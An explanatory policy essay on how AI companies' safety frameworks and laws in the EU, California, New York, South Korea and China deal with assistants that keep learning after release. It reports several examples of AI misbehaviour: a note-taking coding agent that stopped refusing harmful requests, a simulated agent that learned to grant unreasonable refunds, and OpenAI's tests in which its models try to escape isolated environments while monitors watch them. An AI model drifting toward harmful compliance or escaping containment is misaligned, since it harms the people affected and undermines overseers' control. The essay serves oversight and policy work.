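Claude has memory on by default for individual users. Anthropic's policy has no rule on memory, self-written skills or learning in use, though it does not exclude them. Anthropic promises Risk Reports on all its publicly deployed models, with evidence about "relevant model capabilities and behaviors". It could test those models with months of accumulated notes, but it has not committed to doing so.

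Anthropic defines its thresholds by what "AI systems" can do. One covers systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. An assistant with a year of notes is an AI system, so it could cross that threshold even if the model alone could not. But Anthropic's duty to publish an analysis between regular reports depends on models. Anthropic must publish one when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than any model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. A similar duty covers some models that only its staff use.

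If CodeBot were an Anthropic product, its notes could make it much better at a hazardous task without creating a new model. On a natural reading of the policy, Anthropic would then not have to publish anything before its next regular report. The policy works better when the weights are retrained, because each checkpoint is arguably a new model. Anthropic has to compare each checkpoint with the models it has already analysed, not with the previous checkpoint, so fifty small gains would be counted together.

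Anthropic's four thresholds cover basic chemical and biological weapons, novel weapons of the same kinds, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research. None is specifically about hacking, though Anthropic handles some other risks through separate policies. Almost all the experiments on hazardous abilities in learning agents are about hacking, so the best evidence of drift concerns an ability that has no threshold of its own.

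Each Risk Report describes Anthropic's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. With six months between reports, the latest one can describe models as they were seven months ago. In the earlier CodeBot example, the hazardous score rose by 2 points a month, and the developer could tolerate a rise of only 6 points. At that rate, the score would rise by 14 points in seven months. Even with three months between reports, it could rise by 8 points before the next one. Anthropic can test more often than it publishes, but the policy sets no shorter interval for tests.

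An earlier version had a trigger better suited to gradual change. From October 2024, Anthropic planned a comprehensive assessment after six months of accumulated "post-training enhancements", or sooner if effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold. The six-month limit applied whether or not there was a new model. The interval was originally three months, which Anthropic found too short because it led teams to test often rather than test thoroughly and improve their methods. Version 3.4 has no trigger of this kind.

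The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. Presumably they could order Claude to stop saving memories, but no rule specifies when they must. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. Anthropic now firmly commits to delay only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead over other companies, though it would "strongly consider" pausing in others.

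### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as of 18 August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI considers the original framework, which it wrote mostly in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

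OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development too. OpenAI rates models, but takes some of the surrounding system into account. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) rates OpenAI's Astra model Critical for cybersecurity because, "with the right tools and access", it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

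The Frontier Governance Framework has broader wording. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that it requires updates if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise risk. A year of notes could change capabilities materially as easily as new training could. But someone has to notice the change first, and OpenAI writes only that risk assessment "may take place" after deployment, which does not commit it to checking.

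OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, sets out how the company now handles a model from training to release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* describes three stages:

1. During research, models train in isolated computing environments without live internet access. OpenAI tests the barriers by having teams of its models try to escape, and monitors track everything its most capable research models do.
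2. Before employees use a model outside research, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Employees can then use it with access to the internet and company systems.
3. Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and examines the alerts from internal use. Outside organisations also test the most capable models and their protections against misuse.

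OpenAI requires a model and its safeguards to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. It says it has delayed models that did not yet meet its safety standards, including GPT-6.1 Astra. But an assistant that learns after release has no next stage to enter, so this process would not trigger another review. OpenAI also monitors most external use, which can catch harmful actions but reveals little about a new ability that nobody has used yet.

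OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt a job, but halting learning requires different steps. If CodeBot had learned something dangerous, stopping its output would leave the lesson in its notes, where the next session could use it. The developer would have to block new notes and restore an earlier copy of the notes. It could also block new notes while CodeBot kept working. This would inconvenience customers much less than a shutdown, so the developer might be more willing to act on weak evidence.

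OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a model for long-running tasks after it failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. The failures appeared only once some employees were using the model. OpenAI built new tests from the failures and started monitoring whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access. It attributes the failures to the model's persistence, which gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. That explanation does not require a lasting change in the model, so the episode is not evidence of drift.

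OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before "continuing" any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and is still working on a framework for them. Such a rule could matter a great deal for a product like Composer, whose training had no natural end, because its developer would need to decide how many five-hour cycles one safety document could cover. The proposal would not affect learning through notes, which involves no training run.

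OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) introduces a pilot in which four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They would be well placed to ask whether OpenAI tests its products with realistic memories.

### What a system card would need to show

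When developers release a major new model, they usually report its safety tests in a *system card*. For a product with memory, a score on a hazardous task is hard to interpret unless the card also describes what was in the memory store. On the database questions in Continual Learning Bench, Claude Code scored more than twice as high with its experience as without it. A similar gap on a hazardous task could put the two scores on opposite sides of a threshold.

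A developer could test the system on each hazardous task with an empty memory store, with notes from ordinary work, and with notes from deliberate practice on similar tasks. The second test would show how far a typical customer's copy might drift, and the third would show how capable a determined attacker could make a copy. If the developer also tested a copy that does not refuse, as in the earlier CodeBot comparison, the card could report ability and refusals separately for each set of notes.

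### Gains made outside the model

A framework that concentrates on models can miss improvements made elsewhere. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make this argument about AI governance in general. Nine of the eleven researchers work at Google DeepMind and the other two at GovAI. They describe the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI as focused on risks before deployment. In their view, governance centred on the model assumes that its abilities depend mainly on the computing power and data that went into training. They call improvements from other sources "non-model gains" and identify three main kinds:

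- *Inference gain* comes from using more computation to answer a request. One technique let a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters perform as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.
- *Systems gain* comes from tools, scaffolds and similar additions. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to discover a software flaw unknown to the program's makers.
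- *Asset gain* comes from resources that the model's developer lacks, such as classified data or specialised hardware.

Goemans and colleagues treat continual learning as a possible future source of capability gains, because they are mainly thinking of learning that changes a model's weights. But an assistant's notes and skills also fit their description of systems gain, so the problem they describe already includes the most common kind of deployed system that learns.

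They argue that few companies can afford to train a frontier model, but many people can afford to experiment with a scaffold, and a successful design spreads freely. The developer can't try every design before release, so its tests will miss some of what the model can do. Learning in use makes testing even harder, because an assistant can improve without anyone trying to improve it. Goemans and colleagues also warn that a model whose weights keep changing could become unsafe if malicious users poison the data it learns from or if it accidentally unlearns its safety training.

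They suggest that developers ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, instead of looking for the absolute limit of its abilities. The experiment that gave an attacker eight hours and $36 to improve a hacking agent is an example. For a deployed system that learns, the period would have to be as long as customers keep the product, and the customers' ordinary work would supply much of the effort.

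Goemans and colleagues also want developers to watch leaderboards and code-sharing sites for new techniques, and to retest released models when these appear. This would help developers find skills that someone publishes, but not skills that stay in a single customer's files. They also argue that a company whose product is much more capable than the underlying model should take some responsibility for testing the product. Google DeepMind would benefit if its customers did more of this testing, but those customers may be the only ones who can test the finished system, and the model's developer would still have to assess the model.

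### How much generous testing can cover

Goemans and colleagues discuss the objection that the base model still limits what any scaffold can achieve. Many of the best-known systems gains, including Big Sleep's, involved models at or near the frontier. The memory experiments also give the objection some support. On the puzzles that Zhang and colleagues used, GLM 5.2 at its best with memory solved far fewer than GPT-5.5 did without it. Goemans and colleagues reply that as widely available models improve, more people can reach dangerous results, even if the best results still require the best model. They want other kinds of oversight to supplement model testing, not replace it.

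If the base model does set most of the limit, a developer could test it generously before release and leave a margin for later learning. It would give the model many attempts, a good scaffold and expert-written skills, and release it only if

score in generous testing + largest later gain < limit

Suppose a model scores 30% on a test of hazardous capabilities and the limit is 50%, which leaves a margin of 20 points. The developer could release the model if learning can add at most 15 points, but not if it can add 25. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold safety buffer of this general kind. In October 2024 the company replaced the buffer with informal estimates of future improvement, explaining that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

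The size of the largest later gain is still unknown. The Mendel scaffold raised a Qwen model's score on programming exercises by 42 points, and only models that score below 8% would pass a test with a margin that large. That example exaggerates the problem, because Qwen started with a basic scaffold and a generous test would start with a better one. But a test that supplies expert skills can still miss gains from practice. In the Skill∞ experiments, practice on close variants let an agent pass some tasks that it had always failed, even with experts' skills. Evaluators would therefore have to let the model practise too, which would make the test a small version of the simulated histories that Pacchiardi and colleagues propose.

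A safety margin for gains in ability doesn't protect against an assistant refusing fewer harmful requests. The coding agent that took notes on ordinary software bugs began to refuse far fewer of them. A developer can rely less on refusals by adding safeguards outside the assistant. Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological weapons include classifiers, which are separate programs that look for dangerous content, and controls on who gets exemptions from them. An assistant's notes can't alter the classifiers or the controls, though a classifier may still fail to recognise a new kind of request.

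Capability drift matters most for a model just below a threshold. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical for cybersecurity, so getting better at hacking could not move either into a higher category. But Sol is below High for AI self-improvement, which concerns how much a model can contribute to AI research. If months of use made Sol a much better research assistant, it could reach High without a new release.

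## What the law says about systems that learn after release

A company can change its own safety framework, as OpenAI has been doing, but not the laws it must follow. Under most AI laws, duties are triggered by an event, such as the release of a model or a change to one. A system that learns a little every day may never undergo a change that counts as such an event. The EU has the most explicit rules on this problem. California, New York, South Korea and China have laws that apply to some learning systems, though they weren't written for them.

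### Learning that the provider planned

The main EU law is the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act. Its definition of an AI system, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, includes systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". A recital (an explanatory note at the start of an EU law) describes adaptiveness as an ability to learn that lets a system change during use. Because of the word "may", the definition covers both a frozen CodeBot and one that learns.

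The strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems. The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or assists in surgery. Before selling such a system, its provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks it against requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. The provider must repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*. This is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

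The European Commission's *Article 43* makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system are not substantial modifications if the provider predetermined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the provider must have assessed the changes at that time.

Suppose a company sells a version of CodeBot that marks job applicants' programming tests and learns from hiring managers' corrections. The company's plan allows CodeBot to wrongly fail between 5% and 8% of good applicants, with a gap of at most 2 points between men and women. If learning moves the error rate from 7% to 6%, the company doesn't need a new assessment. If the gap reaches 3 points, the change is outside the plan and probably affects compliance, so the company has to assess CodeBot again. It can't avoid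 this by planning for a gap of 20 points, because it would then have to show at the outset that CodeBot met the requirements even with that gap.

This resembles the change plans that the US medical regulator approves, but for many uses no regulator approves the plan. Providers of AI for hiring, exams or credit carry out the assessment themselves. A plan that allows a wide range of changes might therefore go unchallenged until something went wrong.

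CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, notes in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad one takes more work at the start but leaves room for later changes. CERRE wants the European Commission to publish criteria for what counts as a substantial change, with numerical thresholds where feasible, and lists of changes that do and do not qualify.

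A planned change to one system can also make another perform worse. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses an AI system to rate patients' risk before surgery, and a second system uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's provider recalibrates it on newer patients, within its plan, and it becomes more accurate. The second system's alarms may then get worse, because its provider tested it with the old ratings. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification. Agents that exchange skills or notes could affect each other in the same way.

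### Feedback loops and monitoring

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems that keep learning after release so as to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The rule fits an assistant that keeps notes in a memory store at least as well as one that retrains itself, because the notes are outputs that the assistant later reads as inputs. The simulated customer-service agent that learned to grant unreasonable refunds had this kind of feedback loop. But a regulator might take "biased" to mean unfair to some group of people, in which case the rule would not cover the refunds.

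Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still complies. Article 12 requires the system to be able to log events that help identify a substantial modification. These duties resemble Barez's proposal for update logs. However, neither article sets an interval for testing, and a provider could satisfy Article 12 by logging what the system did without logging what it learned.

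The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made monitoring more flexible. The Commission no longer has to prescribe a template for monitoring plans, but it must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

### Start dates and older systems

The same amendments postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready, but left the exception for planned learning unchanged. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Act is expected to take full effect in 2028.

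| Date | What starts to apply in the EU |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | the Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 9 December 2026 | new product liability rules, for products released after that date |
| 20 January 2027 | the Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | high-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring and exams |
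| 2 August 2028 | high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules for it take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the applicant-marking CodeBot goes on sale in November 2027 and learns from every correction for the next three years, its provider could argue that the design includes the learning process, which has not changed. A regulator could reply that the weights are also part of the design and have changed substantially.

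A recital in the original Act equates a significant change with a substantial modification. A substantial modification is a change that the first conformity assessment did not plan for, but this CodeBot never had an assessment, so the recital doesn't settle the question. The amendments don't either. Until a court or the Commission does, a provider has some incentive to release a learning system shortly before the deadline.

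### Whether a general assistant is high-risk

The ordinary CodeBot writes software, which is not on the list of high-risk uses, so its provider has no conformity assessment to repeat, whatever CodeBot learns. CERRE identifies this as a basic difficulty with general-purpose systems, because the test for a substantial modification compares a system with an assessed baseline, which these systems usually lack.

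A customer can turn a general assistant into a high-risk system by giving it a high-risk purpose. If a company uses a chat assistant to build a tool that ranks job applicants, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must have it assessed. CERRE finds the position less clear if personnel staff merely use the assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates.

Learning could move an assistant from the unclear case towards the clear one without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a manager asks for such comparisons every week, and the assistant saves a skill for ranking applicants, which is a high-risk task. But the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies in its instructions, marketing and documentation, and none of those has changed. CERRE concludes that this rule is not well suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

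The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) may narrow this gap. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft extends high-risk classification to agents that coordinate linked actions serving a high-risk purpose. The guidelines will not bind the courts, and they cover only whether a system is high-risk. Separate guidelines will cover what providers of high-risk systems must do.

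One recent ban could apply to a general assistant whose refusals weaken, which is rare in EU law for assistants with no high-risk purpose. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban includes systems not meant for this if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards must also correct misuse that users report. A provider whose image assistant learned to stop refusing requests for such images could therefore break the law without releasing anything new.

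### General-purpose models and the compute threshold

The Act also has rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the language model inside CodeBot. Providers must generally keep technical documentation of these models up to date. If a model's training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes it poses *systemic risk*, and the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk.

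In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission treats all later training by the same provider, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer that retrains CodeBot every five hours therefore has continuing duties for one model, because each retraining doesn't count as a new one.

Different rules apply to a company that retrains someone else's model. Under the guidelines, it becomes a provider in its own right only if

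compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the general threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, the general threshold is 10²⁵ operations. A company whose modification exceeds the limit has to document and assess only that modification.

Live learning would rarely reach this threshold. Training takes roughly 6 operations per weight for each token. If a company retrained a model with 400 billion weights on a billion tokens of customer interactions every day, it would use

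6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10⁹ = 2.4 × 10²¹ operations a day

If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵. The company would reach it after about 11 years if the Commission adds successive updates together. The updates could completely change the model's behaviour long before then. In the earlier experiments, one agent improved at hacking and another lost its refusal behaviour after training that used a negligible fraction of the threshold.

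Notes and skills require no training, so they don't count towards the threshold. The Act also distinguishes a model from a *general-purpose AI system*, which is based on such a model. On the most natural reading, a memory store belongs to the system. A year of notes would then change an assistant without changing its model, and the model's provider would not have modified anything.

### The code of practice

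The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives memory more weight. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, while Meta refused. For a model with systemic risk, a signatory gives a *Model Report* to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that explanation. It is similar to a safety case that lists what would invalidate its evidence.

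The signatory must update the report if it has reason to think that the explanation has been seriously undermined. The code's examples include material changes in how AI systems use the model and in the model's capabilities, propensities or *affordances* (what it can access and act on). Further training, new tools and more computing time per answer can all cause such changes. The code does not list memory as an example, but memory can also cause them.

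The deadline for the new risk assessment and report depends on who made the change. If the developer changes the model deliberately and releases the result, it must finish both before release. Otherwise, it must finish them within a reasonable time of becoming aware of the problem. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or another exception applies.

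Switching on CodeBot's memory is a deliberate change, so any assessment has to come first. The developer does not deliberately make the changes that come from CodeBot's later notes, and the duty to assess them depends on the developer noticing. The code requires signatories to monitor models after release, which Goemans and colleagues cite as a sign that rules are beginning to extend beyond the moment of deployment. But evaluators who always start with an empty memory store could miss changes caused by the notes for a long time.

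The AI Office can investigate more deeply than most outside evaluators. Under the 2026 amendments, it alone supervises most assistants whose developer also makes the underlying model. It can order the developer to give it access to the system and to keep any data it needs to judge compliance. Such an order could preserve CodeBot's update logs and old weights, except for any the developer had already deleted.

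### Machines that learn, and liability for them

From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation applies to safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, such as a camera system that stops a robot arm when a person comes near. An outside body must assess these components before sale. The manufacturer must also include in its risk assessment the hazards it can foresee from the way the machine is meant to evolve.

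The Regulation also limits what learning may change. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in advance, and neither the machine nor its operator may alter settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. Machines with such control systems must not act beyond their defined task and space, and it must always be possible to correct them. These rules resemble the runtime assurance that aviation researchers are studying. They work for a robot arm because it has a defined space to move in, but nobody can draw a similar boundary around everything a programmer might ask of CodeBot.

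The 2026 amendments moved machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

The new Product Liability Directive covers harm that has already happened. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. Judges deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release. A manufacturer can often defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale, but not if the defect came from software within its control, which, according to the recitals, includes machine-learning algorithms.

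Under another recital, a product that changes substantially through continuous learning counts as newly released when the change occurs. This can restart the ten-year limit on claims. It might also make the law apply to a CodeBot that went on sale before 9 December 2026, though no court has had the chance to rule on this.

The Directive does not require companies to test their products, but a company that is liable for harm caused by what its product learns has a reason to find out what the product has learned. This incentive is weaker for a coding assistant than for a household robot, because claims can cover injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not the loss of data used for professional purposes. A family could claim if CodeBot deleted their photographs, but a business that lost its customer database would have to rely on its contract or on other law.

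### The United States, South Korea and China

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the developer's own later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new such model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks in the report.

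SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires a large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. One company could count any measurable gain on a hazardous task as a substantial modification, while another could count only new training runs. Because the framework is public, outsiders can at least criticise the choice. The state can also fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework.

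Amendments made New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, similar to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Such a report could reveal drift, but only after it had caused an incident.

No general federal statute covers frontier models. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order does not itself repeal them, so the California rules continue to apply unless a court or Congress decides otherwise.

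South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life cycle if the system was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and meets further criteria. This duty applies whether or not a change to the system counts as a modification. However, the Act is vague about how often developers must test, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

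In China, a public AI service that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment before launch. Under rules from 2018, the provider must assess the service again when it adds relevant functions or when new technology greatly changes how the service works and its potential influence. Memory could qualify as a new function. These rules mainly concern content and public order, so an assistant that gradually became better at hacking would probably not trigger them.

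### One assistant, three ways of learning

Suppose CodeBot's developer trained the underlying model itself, is large enough for all these laws to apply, and has signed the EU code. The developer first gives each customer's CodeBot a private memory. A year later, it starts copying useful skills from one customer's CodeBot to all the others. Finally, it retrains the weights on live use every five hours. The table shows when each set of rules would require a new assessment or report.

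| Rules | Private memory | Shared skills | Live weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, ordinary programming | never under the high-risk rules | never under the high-risk rules | never under the high-risk rules |
| AI Act, marking job applicants' tests | when learning leaves the plan and affects compliance | the same | the same |
| EU code of practice | before launch if memory undermines the Model Report, and later if the developer notices a problem | before sharing a skill that undermines the report | before releasing weights that undermine the report |
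| SB 53 | probably never | probably never | when the developer's own criterion is met |
| South Korea | continuing duty, no set trigger | the same | the same |

With private memory, the developer's clearest duty arises on the day it switches the feature on, but the risk grows afterwards as notes accumulate. A developer could satisfy the code at launch by testing CodeBot with realistic notes, and nothing obliges it to examine any particular customer's copy. In the version that marks applicants' tests, one employer's notes might take its copy outside the plan while every other copy stays within it. It is unclear whether the provider must then reassess CodeBot as a whole or only that copy.

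The developer's position is easier to define when it sends a skill to every customer, because it chose to distribute that file and can test it first. If customers exchange skills among themselves, the developer makes no such decision. An employer who installs a skill that turns CodeBot into a tool for ranking staff could become the provider of a high-risk system, probably without knowing it.

Live weight updates fall most clearly under the rules because a retrained model has clearly changed, but each update may be too small to trigger a report. Suppose the developer's criterion under SB 53 is a gain of 5 points on a test of hazardous capabilities, and each checkpoint adds 0.05. A developer that compares each checkpoint with the one before never has to report, while one that compares each with the last version it reported on has to report after 100 checkpoints, or about three weeks. SB 53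 doesn't specify which comparison to use. The EU code handles this better because it requires the developer to ask whether the existing Model Report still holds.

### Broad readings and new rules

Regulators could cover much of what a system learns after release by interpreting existing terms broadly. SB 53 defines an AI model as a kind of "machine-based system", so a court could decide that an assistant with a memory store is a modified model. CERRE's list of changes that might affect a high-risk system's compliance includes new data sources, new scaffolding and revised system prompts. A note that CodeBot reads at the start of every session works much like a revised prompt. Treating notes and weights alike would also stop a developer from avoiding its duties by storing a lesson as text instead of training it into the weights.

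A broad reading could take effect sooner than a new law. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the Act's last rules won't apply until 2028. A broad reading also need not require providers to repeat every test. Under general EU product guidance, which CERRE cites, a manufacturer doesn't have to retest aspects that a modification didn't affect. If notes affect only CodeBot's refusals, the provider could retest those and keep its other results.

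The main objection is that companies would not know their legal obligations. If every saved note could be a modification, a developer with a million customers might have to carry out a million assessments. CERRE warns that a low threshold could also turn many ordinary users of general-purpose systems into providers of high-risk ones. Regulators would probably ignore most changes, so the rule's application would depend on their discretion.

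In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative article, Barez argues for new rules because current frameworks assume a line between development and deployment, and learning in use removes it. Version numbers lose their meaning when there is no natural point at which one version ends. Harm also becomes harder to trace to its cause. He suggests *continuous certification*, in which regulators would watch a system's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once.

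The strongest reason for a new rule is that the code of practice requires a developer to act only after becoming aware of a change, which gives it little reason to look hard for one. A duty to test at fixed times would remove the advantage of not looking. Goemans and colleagues also discuss rules that apply to the company or the finished system, as well as rules for the model. If a company-wide duty required testing products as customers use them, it would not matter whether a system stored a lesson in its notes or in its weights.

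Legislators would have trouble writing the details now. Barez says none of his proposals is fully developed, and no one has shown which measure of drift predicts danger in a language model, so a fixed numerical limit could soon be wrong. A more modest law could require each developer to choose a drift bound and a testing interval, justify them to a regulator, compare every version with the last one assessed, and keep enough old states to investigate an accident. California already requires large developers to explain their own criterion, so the main addition would be a regulator with the power to reject it.

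The Commission could recommend most of this for high-risk systems in the monitoring guidance it must issue by September 2027. That guidance will not apply to a general coding assistant, even one that has learned to break into computers.
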